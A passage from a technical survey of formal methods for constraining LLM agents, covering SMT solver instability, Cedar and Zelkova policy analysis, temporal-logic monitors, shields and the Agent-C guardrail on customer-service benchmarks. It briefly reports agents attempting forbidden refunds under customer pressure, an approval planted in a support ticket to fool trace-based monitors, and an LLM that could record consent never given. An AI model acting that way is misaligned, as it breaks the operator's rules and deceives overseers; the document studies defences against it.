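A solver may return unsat for a query, then time out after an engineer renames a variable. This is called proof instability. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues measured it in *Mariposa* (2023) on 17,043 queries from six program verification projects. They varied each query in three ways that preserve its meaning, by reordering its statements, renaming its symbols or giving Z3 a new random seed. For each kind of change, they ran a sample of 60 versions of the query, each with a 60-second limit.

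They classed a query as unstable if Z3 proved between 5% and 95% of its versions, or if the three kinds of change gave different results. With the newest Z3 version at the time, 2.6% of all queries were unstable, and 5.0% of those in the worst project. At the overall rate, a project with 2,000 queries would have about 50 proofs that might fail after a harmless edit. The study probably understates the problem, because the queries came from finished projects whose developers had already repaired the worst cases.

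Raising the time limit to 150 seconds hardly reduced the share of unstable queries in the two projects where Zhou and colleagues tested this. Upgrading the solver can make stable queries unstable. This happened to 285 queries between two Z3 versions released about a year apart, and two small changes in how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" accounted for 192 of them.

In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) tested Z3 and cvc5 on queries from other kinds of software analysis and from a solver competition. They changed the queries only by reordering statements, and they also counted a query as unstable if its running times varied by as much as their average. In random samples, between 0% and 9% of the queries were unstable. Among hard queries, on which at least one solver had timed out, the share reached 29% for Z3 on one type of program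 analysis. These studies used software queries, which are often very long. A query about refund permissions is usually much shorter, so it may well be more stable.

*A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of instability in 11 unstable queries. Put in terms of agents, its smallest example states that agent a may delete or may refund, and that no agent may do either. The second statement has the pattern "x may delete". The two statements contradict each other, so the correct answer is unsat, but Z3 returns unsat for only half of the possible search orders and "unknown" for the other half.

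If Z3 first assumes that *a* may delete, the pattern matches, and the resulting instance refutes both possibilities. If it first assumes that *a* may refund, the "or" is already true, so Z3 treats the part about deleting as irrelevant and excludes it from pattern matching. Z3 then creates no instance and stops with "unknown".

In another case, a query required Z3 to compute several powers of 2 from a recursive definition. The depth limit allowed 32 steps, but 2⁶⁴ needs 64. Z3 succeeded only when it happened to compute smaller powers first and could reuse those steps. Raising the limit solved the problem.

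Of the 11 cases, six were due to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to wrong assumptions about how patterns work. Cebeci and colleagues conjecture from this that most instability in program verification is fixable and not a consequence of undecidability. They did not select the queries systematically, so the evidence is suggestive at best. None of the 11 cases was due to a matching loop, although *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) cites earlier work that identified such loops as a key factor.

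Their later work on depth limits supports the conjecture for "unknown" answers. Z3 could assign different depths to the same term depending on search order, so a depth limit blocked a needed instance only in some runs. Cebeci and colleagues corrected this in Z3 5.0 and tested 5,500 versions of 55 queries, most of them known to be unstable. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts barely changed, from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the runs still ended without an answer.

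Developers can also reduce instability by changing their formulas. *Cazamariposas* (2025), a repair tool, fixed 70% of the unstable queries in its tests, and 87% of those repairs involved only one quantifier. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one project had almost no unstable queries. Its developers had used few quantifiers, chosen patterns by hand and turned off the non-linear arithmetic solver.

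Two other projects in that study are versions of the same security software. One team wrote it in Dafny, whose queries are often undecidable, and another rewrote part of it in a system that allows only a decidable fragment of first-order logic. For comparable features, 4.27% of the queries were unstable in the Dafny version and 0.52% in the rewrite. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the decidable fragment may not explain the whole gap.

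## How does the Cedar policy language keep its analysis decidable?

To let a solver analyse any policy, Cedar's developers at AWS limited what policies can express so that every analysis question can be written as a formula without quantifiers. Most of these limits are omissions, such as having no loops. Groups that contain other groups were harder to handle, because the obvious way to describe them to a solver uses the quantifier "for every".

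### Two uses in AgentCore

A Cedar policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that limits which users, actions and resources it covers, and optional conditions. This policy lets a refund agent issue refunds of up to $200:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 200 };
```

The principal is the user identified by an access token, and *context.input* holds the arguments of the tool call. AgentCore's gateway evaluates such policies on each tool call. It also evaluates them when the agent asks which tools exist, leaving the arguments open, and omits every tool that the policies would deny regardless of the arguments.

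Only the analysis of the policies uses a solver. AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in English, which an LLM translates into Cedar. The analysis then checks for policies that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the results guide corrections. It does not catch a translation that has $2,000 where the administrator wrote $200.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy set. In one of AWS's examples, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the refusal applies only to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets a discount it was previously refused, even though the added condition makes the policy look stricter. A checker can use the solver to check whether the new policies allow any request that the old ones deny, and whether the old ones allow any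 that the new ones deny. Together, the results show whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each set allows something the other denies.

### What the language leaves out

Conditions in Cedar can compare values, look up attributes, match strings against simple patterns and combine tests with "and", "or" and "not". Policies cannot contain general loops, define functions or use quantifiers. According to Cutler and colleagues, evaluation time generally grows in proportion to the size of the policies, and at worst in proportion to the square of that size.

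Some ordinary rules therefore depend on values that the application must compute. A policy can test whether a set contains given values, but it cannot apply a condition to each member. For the rule "every item in the order must cost less than $100", the application has to find the highest price and pass it to Cedar. The application also has to multiply quantity by price, because Cedar multiplies integers only by constants. The analysis would stay decidable without this second limit, since Cedar's integers have 64 bits, but multiplying two variables can make the formulas much slower to solve.

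Recursion is harder to replace. In Datalog, two rules were enough to say that an agent may direct anyone along a chain of delegations. In Cedar, the application can record each agent as a child of the agent that delegates to it, and supply all of each agent's ancestors with the data. If the planner delegates to the worker and the worker to a helper, the helper's ancestors are the worker and the planner. When the planner wants to direct the helper, the condition "resource in principal" is therefore true, and Cedar can check it with one look-up. However, Cedar's hierarchy cannot contain a circle, so the company could not record the delegations this way if the helper also delegated back to the planner, a case Datalog could handle.

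Rego, the policy language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, is based on Datalog and allows more general searches. Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build because the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. They also found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego at evaluating requests in three example applications. Part of the gap comes from their decision to have the Rego policies compute group membership, and they note that Rego scales much better when membership is computed beforehand.

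### From a policy to a formula

The refund formula in the first section had five unknown values, but a Cedar analysis has to cover every possible request and every possible entity store, which may contain any number of users, groups and resources. Cedar's compiler represents the store by uninterpreted functions. One maps each entity to its attributes, and others map it to its sets of ancestors. The condition "resource in CS" becomes "CS is a member of ancestors(resource)". A policy contains only finitely many such terms, however large the store is, so the formula needs no quantifier.

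The compiler also has to represent errors. A schema check rules out most of them in advance, but not arithmetic overflow. Suppose a company writes its daily limit as a prohibition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.spent + context.amount > 500 };
```

If *spent* is 100 and *amount* is 9,223,372,036,854,775,800, the sum is too large for a 64-bit integer and the policy produces an error. Torlak defines a request as satisfying a Cedar policy only if the policy evaluates to true, so this prohibition does not apply and some other policy may permit the refund. The payment system would presumably reject such an amount, but the policy has failed to enforce the limit. If the company instead writes the limit as a condition of the permit, that permit does not apply when the sum overflows. Cedar's analysis library (Cedar, 2025) includes a check that a policy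 never produces an error, which can find this case before deployment.

### Groups inside groups

If the formula does not restrict the ancestor functions, the solver can return the earlier false alarm in which two teams are each inside the other. Two rules exclude this:

```
for every team t:         t is not in ancestors(t)
for every t and every u:  if u is in ancestors(t),
                          then ancestors(u) ⊆ ancestors(t)
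```

The first makes the hierarchy acyclic and the second makes it transitive. Both contain "for every", and Cutler and colleagues report that these quantifiers make the encoding undecidable and cause timeouts or "unknown" answers.

Cedar's compiler avoids the quantifiers by grounding the two rules on the footprint, a finite set that covers every entity the policy can reach. To find the footprint, it collects every expression in the policy that stands for an entity. For "principal in resource.readers", these are *principal*, *resource* and *resource.readers*. The set is finite because a policy without loops can follow only a fixed number of links from one entity to another.

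For the condition "A is in B, and B is in A", the footprint contains A and B. The compiler adds four statements:

```
1.  A is not in ancestors(A)
2.  B is not in ancestors(B)
3.  if B is in ancestors(A), then ancestors(B) ⊆ ancestors(A)
4.  if A is in ancestors(B), then ancestors(A) ⊆ ancestors(B)
```

The condition makes B an ancestor of A, so by statement 3 every ancestor of B is also an ancestor of A. Since A is an ancestor of B, A would be its own ancestor, which contradicts statement 1. The solver therefore returns unsat, and the false alarm disappears. A footprint of ten expressions adds at most 10 statements about circles and, for each type of shared ancestor, at most 100 about transitivity.

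### Repairing a faulty model

The grounded rules say nothing about entities outside the footprint, so the solver's model may still contain an impossible hierarchy there. Torlak shows how to turn such a model into a genuine counterexample. Her example is an online learning platform with one policy, which permits any user to take a course if the course is in the category CS and has level "100". The analysis tests whether this policy denies every request. It looks for a request that the policy allows:

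```
1.  CS is not in category_ancestors(CS)
2.  if CS is in course_ancestors(resource),
    then category_ancestors(CS) ⊆ course_ancestors(resource)
3.  CS is in course_ancestors(resource)
    and level(resource) = "100"
```

The first two statements are the grounded hierarchy rules, and the third comes from the policy. The solver finds a model in which the resource is a course named "Lean 101" and every course has level "100". In this model, every course has the ancestors CS and All, and every category has the ancestor All. These values satisfy all three statements, but All is a category, so it is its own ancestor. The formula does not prevent this because the policy never refers to All.

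The repair keeps the ancestors of the entities in the footprint and removes those of all others:

| Entity | Ancestors in the solver's model | Ancestors after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 101 | CS, All | CS, All |
| CS | All | All |
| All | All | none |
| Any other course | CS, All | none |
| Any other category | All | none |

The policy gives the same result as before because it only examines the ancestors of entities in its footprint. The repaired hierarchy also obeys both rules everywhere. The formula guarantees them within the footprint, and entities outside it have no ancestors, so they cannot be part of a cycle or have ancestors that their descendants lack.

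The model still covers infinitely many possible courses and categories, while a real entity store is finite. But for a formula without quantifiers, the solver describes each function by a finite table and one default value. The program can therefore keep only the entities that appear in the policy, the request or these tables, but it must keep all of these, because Cedar can produce an error when it looks up an entity missing from the store. The final counterexample is a request by Alice to take Lean 101, with a store in which Lean 101 belongs to CS and CS belongs to All. An engineer can run this request through Cedar and see that the policy allows it.

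### What the proofs guarantee

Torlak proved two theorems about this analysis in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs:

- **Soundness:** if the solver is correct and the analysis reports that the policies deny everything, they deny every well-formed request.
- **Completeness:** if the solver is correct and the analysis returns a counterexample, it is well formed and the policies allow the request in it.

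A request is well formed if it and its store match the schema, the hierarchy is acyclic and transitive, and no entity is missing. A well-formed request may still be one that could never occur in the company. For instance, the request with a negative *spent* in the earlier false alarm is well formed if the schema declares *spent* only as an integer.

Both theorems assume a correct solver, but TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug in cvc5, the solver Cedar uses, that could invalidate proofs about certain cryptographic programs. The bug was in the solver for finite fields, a kind of arithmetic that Cedar's formulas do not use, but a similar one could affect strings or sets. A wrong counterexample is easy to detect by evaluating its request with Cedar's ordinary engine, as a sample program in Cedar's documentation does. If the solver wrongly returns unsat,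 there is no request to evaluate, and the analysis reports a false property as proved.

The theorems also describe only what follows once the analysis has returned a result, and do not guarantee that it will return one. Cedar's formulas belong to a decidable fragment, but cvc5 may lack a complete procedure for some combination of strings, sets, machine integers and functions that a policy can produce. In Cedar's documentation, the code that communicates with the solver accordingly has a value for "unknown" as well as for sat and unsat.

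Even a complete procedure could take too long. A Cedar condition can combine any number of yes-or-no attributes with "and", "or" and "not", so checking whether a policy denies everything is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability (SAT). All known algorithms for SAT take exponential time in the worst case, so a service that runs the analysis needs a time limit.

Torlak reports 21,747 lines of proof, compared with 2,239 lines for the models of the compiler and the other components, including 566 lines of unproved code around the solver. The proofs took 505 hours and the models 158. An earlier attempt in Dafny had produced about 8,000 lines of fragile, hard-to-maintain proof for only part of Cedar. Once the Lean version existed, five analyses took one working day to write and prove. AWS then rewrote the software in Rust for production. The proofs do not cover the Rust version directly, so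 the developers test it every day by comparing its results with those of the Lean version on random inputs.

### How long the checks take

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. It checked whether each policy always allows or always denies, and whether one policy implies another. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found probable mistakes in three of the eight applications, such as a policy that has no effect because another already permits the same requests.

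All 1,527 queries together took about 23 seconds, and no application needed more than 7 seconds, so the medians are unlikely to mask very slow queries. In four of the applications, the median solving time rounded to zero, probably because the compiler had already simplified many formulas to true or false. According to Cedar's documentation, the analysis calls the solver only if necessary.

These applications have between 2 and 15 policies each, so we can infer little from the results about a company with hundreds of policies or unusually complicated conditions. Cutler and colleagues had earlier tested whole policy sets from three applications, also small, by checking whether a rewritten set was equivalent to the original. The rewriting replaced one policy for a list of actions with a separate policy for each action. The two sets are equivalent until someone adds an action to a group on the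 list, because the original policy then covers that action and the separate policies do not. Across the three applications, the median check took between about 45 and 135 milliseconds, whether or not the sets were equivalent.

### Zelkova, a sound analysis that can raise false alarms

AWS had already built an analyser, Zelkova, for the policies that control access to its cloud services. These policies use a simpler language than Cedar, AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), which has no entity hierarchy or nested expressions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* explains that Zelkova compares two policies by testing whether the second allows every request that the first allows. A user can therefore write a requirement as a second policy that sets an upper limit on access.

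In their example, one policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. A second policy lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy allows everything the first does. But it also lets the general public read the folder, including the class roster, which comparing the policy with an upper limit would reveal.

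Most of the difficulty comes from text patterns in which * stands for any sequence of characters. The pattern "ab*bc" requires a string to begin with "ab" and end with "bc". The string "abc" meets both conditions but does not match the pattern, because the same "b" cannot count twice. The encoding has to exclude such strings explicitly. Otherwise, a pattern in an allow statement could cause a false alarm about excessive access, and one in a deny statement could make the analysis miss a real violation.

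With these patterns, Zelkova's problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is decidable but as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Backes and colleagues still found that 99% of policy questions took less than 160 milliseconds. Zelkova now handles over a billion solver queries a day and calls several solvers instead of relying on one, according to AWS's *Zelkova*. At the same rate, about ten million queries a day would take longer than 160 milliseconds.

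Torlak describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, so Zelkova's proofs are reliable but it may report violations that cannot occur. Decidability does not prevent these false alarms, because a solver can answer every formula correctly even when the formulas do not match the policy language exactly. Cedar's designers avoided this problem by developing the language and its encoding together, while Zelkova's developers had to work with a language that AWS customers already used.

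### Facts that the application must supply

Cedar can use the result of a computation that it cannot perform. For example, to block suspicious refunds, a company can run a separate fraud model and pass its score to Cedar as a number. The analysis can then prove that no refund with a score above 80 is permitted, but not that the scores are right.

In AWS's examples, the customer's tier comes from the access token, which the LLM cannot alter. But one example policy forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it reads that date from the LLM's tool call. If the LLM mistakenly gives a date within the last 90 days, the policy does not block a late refund. To enforce the rule, either the refund tool would have to check the date against the order record, or the application would have to get the date from that record before Cedar evaluates the call.

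Cedar evaluates each request separately and stores nothing between requests, so to enforce the $500 daily limit, the application has to keep the day's total and supply it as *spent* with each request. Suppose the agent has already refunded $400 that day and proposes two more refunds of $80 at once. If the application reads the total for both requests before it records either refund, Cedar compares 400 + 80 = 480 with the limit both times and permits both, and the day's refunds reach $560.

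## What changes when a rule concerns a sequence of actions?

Suppose the refund agent issues six $90 refunds in one day, each to the card used to pay for the order. None is above $200, so none needs approval, and a checker that examines each call separately allows all six. The first five add up to $450. The sixth brings the total to $540, which exceeds the $500 daily limit, although nothing in the call itself distinguishes it from the first.

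Cedar relies on the application to supply the day's total. A checker can instead keep the trace, the sequence of the agent's actions so far with their inputs and results, and test the rules against it. It can then also enforce rules about order, such as "identify the customer before you read an order", and obligations, such as "refund every return you accept".

### A logic of before and after

Temporal logics add words for time to "and", "or" and "not". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Some versions also look back, with operators such as "once", which means "now or at some earlier step". The rule about identification, applied to refunds, becomes:

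```
always ( refund  implies  once identified )
```

A program can check this rule while the agent works, using a single bit of memory to record whether the agent has identified the customer.

Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, but a customer-service session ends. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied a version for finite runs, in which some rules have a different meaning. On an infinite run, "Always, eventually the agent reports to a supervisor" requires the agent to keep reporting forever. On a finite run, it requires only that the last action is a report, because that report comes at or after every step.

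The daily limit doesn't fit this logic directly because it needs a sum. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that LTL about the past has no numeric aggregation and lists three remedies: a finite encoding, a first-order temporal logic with aggregation, or a language that computes on streams of numbers. A finite encoding of the refund limit could use one yes-or-no statement for each possible total from $0 to $500. With aggregation, an engineer could write "at every refund, that day's refunds add up to at most 500".

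*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies MonPoly, a monitor for a first-order temporal logic with time limits, to agents' tool calls. The logic can relate data in one call to data in another, so its rules can make finer distinctions than rules on single calls. But according to the same paper, such rules depend on trace content that an attacker can write into. The false approval planted in a support ticket, described in the first section, is an example.

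### Searching every run of a finite system

Unlike a monitor, which checks one trace, model checking examines every possible run of a system before anyone starts it. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program searches for a run that breaks the rule.

For the $500 daily refund limit, the state can be the total refunded so far that day. At each step, the agent may propose a refund of any whole number of dollars from 1 to 200. If the gate checks only single calls, the search finds a violation after three steps, such as refunds of $200, $200 and $101. If the gate also checks the total, the search visits the 501 totals from $0 to $500, finds no permitted step that takes the total above $500, and stops. The limit then holds for any number of refunds.

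To check a rule about the order of actions, the program translates the negated rule into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the traces that break the rule, and searches the system and the automaton together. The search always ends if the system has finitely many states. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the system but exponentially with the length of the rule. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like Zelkova's.

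The number of states is usually a bigger obstacle than the length of the rule, since rules tend to be short. If the shop sets a separate $500 limit for each of three customers, the system has 501³ combinations of totals, or about 126 million, and each further customer multiplies that by 501.

A model checker can even include the LLM in the system it checks, under strict conditions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this for small simulated tasks, such as driving a taxi on a grid without running out of fuel. Their tool describes each reachable state to the LLM in a prompt, takes the action it chooses, and adds to its model of the task only the states that action can lead to. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of a bad outcome, such as an empty tank.

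This works because the LLM's choice depends only on the current state. Gross and his colleagues give the LLM no memory of earlier steps and fix the random seeds, so the same prompt always produces the same action. But a customer-service agent's next action depends on the whole conversation, so every different conversation is a different state, and there are infinitely many unless something limits their length.

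### When the data have no limit

An infinite number of states can make the question undecidable. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a program with only two counters can simulate any Turing machine, if it can add 1 to each counter, subtract 1, and test for zero. An agent workflow that tracks the numbers of open tickets and unused vouchers could have these operations. If the numbers have no maximum, no procedure can decide for every such workflow whether it ever reaches a refund.

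*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for agents controlled by a neural network. The network takes the environment's state, a list of real numbers, and returns an action. The environment then moves to one of finitely many next states. The network and the environment are both piecewise linear, meaning that each follows a linear formula within each of several regions.

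Two real numbers can store a Turing machine's whole tape, one for each side of the head. If the symbols to the right of the head are 1, 2 and 0, the environment can hold them as 0.120. To move the head right, it multiplies this number by 10 and splits the result, 1.20, into the symbol 1 and the remainder 0.20. Each instruction of the machine becomes a linear formula for one region, so the system reaches a state marked "accept" exactly when the machine halts.

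It is therefore undecidable whether such a system must eventually reach a given kind of state, even if the system has only one starting state and makes no random choices. It is also undecidable whether such a system satisfies an arbitrary formula of computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that distinguishes what happens on every possible path from what happens on at least one.

Akintunde and colleagues recover decidability by limiting the number of steps. In their bounded version of CTL, each formula covers a fixed number of steps, as in "on every path, the system is safe for the first 20 steps". A program can write out all 20 steps as one set of linear constraints. Each unit in the network returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so one yes-or-no variable per unit and step records which case applies. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programming can decide these constraints,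 even though there may be infinitely many starting states. The problem is PSPACE-hard, and the best upper bound they give is coNEXPTIME, so the worst case is still very slow. The check also covers only the steps within the bound, so a five-step check would not detect the refund that breaks the limit in the opening example.

### A robot with finite data

Another way to keep the question decidable is to limit the data but not the length of the sequence. *SafeTap*, a 2026 conference paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez, does this for a simulated four-legged robot. An LLM translates commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit action that encodes the gait, speed and so on. Sensor readings for terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery take another 20 bits. Each step therefore has a finite number of possible combinations of action and readings, 2³⁷ or about 137 billion.

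The rules are LTL formulas about these bit-vectors. One requires that the speed is always at most 3 on slippery ground. Before the robot runs, a program constructs a shield, which reads each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The construction treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses the readings and the shield chooses the action. The shield needs a strategy that keeps the rules whatever the environment does, so it must also avoid actions that obey the rules now but leave no way to obey them later. With finite data, a program can always decide whether such a strategy exists. The worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the rules, and wide bit-vectors increase it further.

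Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated robots in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. Without the shield, the robots committed 495 safety violations when a human operator gave the commands and 560 when an LLM planned the route. With the shield, they committed none. This result is expected from the shield's construction if the simulator gives it correct readings, but a real robot's sensors can be wrong.

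The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step because most of the computation happens in advance, leaving only a table look-up. The paper also reports about 3.6 milliseconds for the LLM's translation. That seems implausibly fast for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which runs on remote servers, so the comparison between the two times is doubtful.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a single run and stop it when the next step would break a rule. A run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Recent work on agents, such as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), still cites Schneider's paper.

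The daily limit is a safety property. Once the total reaches $540, no later action can undo the breach, but the monitor can prevent it by blocking the sixth refund. "Refund every accepted return eventually" is not a safety property on infinite runs, because the refund may still come however long the customer has waited. The monitor therefore can't detect a violation at any step.

A deadline turns an obligation to act into a safety property. If a rule requires a refund within three days, a monitor can detect a violation when the third day ends. But it can't prevent the violation by blocking actions, because the violation is a failure to act. Some safety properties therefore can't be enforced by blocking actions, although every property that can be enforced this way is a safety property.

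Some rules concern how traces relate to one another. Checking whether the agent would have refused the same refund to a customer with a different name requires comparing two runs, and a monitor records only one.

A monitor that can replace or add actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop a run. The robot's shield, for example, can replace an unstable gait with a walk, so it can fulfil an obligation itself. A payment gate could do the same if the company allowed it to issue overdue refunds, but the gate would then be moving money that the agent never proposed to move.

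### A finished trace and an unfinished one

A monitor can try to answer two questions, and the easier one is whether the trace so far satisfies the rule. Suppose an agent identifies the customer, reads the order and issues a refund, which gives a trace of three events. The rule "every refund comes after an identification" contains "for every" and "there exists" when written in logic, but with three events it reduces to a few comparisons. Event 1 must not be a refund. If event 2 is a refund, event 1 must be an identification, and if event 3 is a refund, event 1 or event 2 must be one. The trace already contains all the values, so the checker only has to evaluate these comparisons.

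*VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for the skills that developers write for agents, relies on this simplification. It combines each rule with the recorded events into a formula without quantifiers and makes one solver query per decision. If a run breaks a rule, the solver's proof identifies the call responsible. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same temporal rules to score finished traces and to check each proposed call before it runs. The check is applied to the prefix, which is the trace up to and including that call.

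It is harder to check whether the agent can still finish without breaking a rule. Suppose it has refunded $450 today, and the shop promises a same-day refund for every return it accepts. A customer now wants to return a $90 item. Accepting the return breaks no rule yet, but the agent will then have to break one, because paying would exceed the daily limit and not paying would break the promise. A monitor that checks only the prefix lets the agent accept the return and detects the conflict when it is too late to avoid a violation.

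Anticipatory monitoring reports a violation as soon as no continuation of the sequence can satisfy the rule. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) compares two methods for this. Progression rewrites the rule after each event into a rule that the remaining events must satisfy. The automata-based method builds an automaton beforehand and marks every state from which it can still accept. The monitor then only has to follow the automaton and check whether the current state is marked, but the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the rule.

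Both methods always stop for ordinary LTL, because the rule contains finitely many yes-or-no statements. When events contain numbers and strings, the monitor has to search for a continuation of unknown length, with values that are not yet in the record. In general, no procedure can decide whether such a continuation exists.

### Agent-C's rules

Agent-C, the system that *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* introduced in December 2025, addresses this harder question with a solver. Its rules take five basic forms:

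| Form | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition |
| Before | Every call to one tool has an earlier call to another |
| After | Every call to one tool has a later call to another |
| Seq | Somewhere in the trace, a call to one tool precedes a call to another |

Engineers can combine these rules with "and", "or" and "not". Negating a Seq rule forbids a sequence, such as reading a customer's file and later sending an e-mail outside the company.

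A rule can refer to arguments, to the results of earlier calls, and to the company's records through queries that the tools' developers provide. One published rule requires that before the agent reads an order, it has successfully looked up the customer by e-mail address and the order belongs to that customer. Rules cannot refer to future results or records, because nobody knows them yet.

Agent-C's grammar has no sum over events, so Agent-C cannot add up the six refunds itself and would need a query that returns the day's total. As with Cedar, simultaneous refunds could still exceed the limit, because Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the records during a check.

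Some published rules are looser than the policy they formalise. The shop's policy allows gift-card refunds only to an existing card, but the formula accepts any destination whose identifier contains "gift_card". That check alone does not ensure that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The agent must also have the customer's consent before it changes an order, and it records that consent by calling a special tool. Since the LLM makes the call itself, it could record consent that the customer never gave.

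### From rules to a question about the future

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic with quantifiers over time. A Before rule for tools P and Q becomes:

```
for every time t:  if the agent calls P at time t,
                   then there is a time s < t
                   at which the agent calls Q
                   and the stated conditions hold
```

An After rule has *s* > *t* instead. The conditions can compare, add and multiply numbers, and join strings or measure their length. Other formulas state that the trace ends at some time and that nothing follows the end.

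When the LLM proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3. If they are jointly satisfiable, there is at least one continuation of the trace that obeys the rules, and the call may run. Requiring every continuation to obey the rules would reject almost every call, because an agent could always break a rule later.

Suppose the rules say that a refund must follow every accepted return. When the agent proposes to accept a return, Z3 can find a continuation in which the refund comes next and the session then ends, so the call passes. If the agent tries to end the session without a refund, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and the session closes with an error. Now suppose the agent must identify the customer before reading an order. If its first call reads an order, the formula is immediately unsatisfiable, because there is no earlier time when the agent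 could have identified the customer.

A satisfiable formula guarantees less than the robot's shield does. The shield has an action that obeys the rule whatever the environment does, while Z3 only has to find one possible future that satisfies the formula, and it can fill in favourable tool results. For the $90 return, the day's total comes from a query that Agent-C runs when the agent proposes a refund. The formula doesn't link the result of a future query to the $450 already paid. Z3 can therefore use a lower total, and the agent may accept a return that it cannot refund that day.

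### What happens when Z3 does not answer

The paper describes its method as a "sound decision procedure". Its soundness is easy to confirm, but no procedure can decide every formula that the rule language can express. For example, an Exists rule can require a call whose whole-number arguments solve a given polynomial equation. Whether any trace satisfies this rule depends on whether the equation has a solution, and Matiyasevich's theorem shows that no general procedure can determine that. The published customer-service rules are much simpler.

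Z3 therefore has a two-minute limit per query. Agent-C's algorithms let a call through only if Z3 returns sat, and they discard it if Z3 returns unsat or "unknown" or runs out of time. A timeout therefore cannot let a forbidden call through, and the paper's soundness theorem still holds, provided that Z3's sat results are correct and the records are accurate.

The drawback is that Agent-C may refuse a lawful call. The theorem does not guarantee that lawful calls pass, and the paper does not discuss timeouts. After a refusal, the system has the LLM generate another call. When it runs out of attempts, it records an error message and the agent continues. A customer might wait two minutes for each attempt. If the final check times out, the session closes with an error even though the agent may have done everything required. A second theorem guarantees compliance for whole sessions, but only for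 those that end without this error.

Agent-C needs the solver to return sat, whereas *ATA* and Cedar's analysis prove a property by unsat. Sat is the harder answer to get when rules contain quantifiers, but getting it may often be easy in practice. If the continuation ends soon, all later times look the same, and Z3 can treat them as one case. How often this succeeds needs to be measured.

### Results on customer-service tasks

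The evaluation of Agent-C uses τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks in which one LLM plays the customer and another the agent. The evaluation adds 17 adversarial cases to each group, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, the customer demands that a refund go to her PayPal account instead of the original payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund without a guardrail, although its instructions contained the rule against it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

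Each experiment ran three times. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the share of tasks in which the agent kept the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, Claude kept the rules in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it completed the harmful request in 5 of those 17.

Perfect conformance is expected given the soundness theorem, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works and does not test whether the formal rules capture the policy. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the English policy, and an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B again scored 100% on the ordinary retail tasks. But the one generated rule that the paper compares with a handwritten version is weaker. The handwritten rule lets the agent read a customer's details only if the look-up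 returned that customer. The generated rule requires only that some look-up succeeded, so after identifying one customer, the agent could read another's details. The paper calls both versions correct. Ordinary tasks are unlikely to expose this weakness because the customers in them ask about their own accounts.

Strict rules did not generally make the agents less useful. The paper defines utility as the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule:

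| Model and tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | not tested | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |

The paper's abstract gives higher averages for the first two models. For Claude with Agent-C, it gives 75.2%, but weighting the retail and airline results by the number of tasks gives 69.3%.

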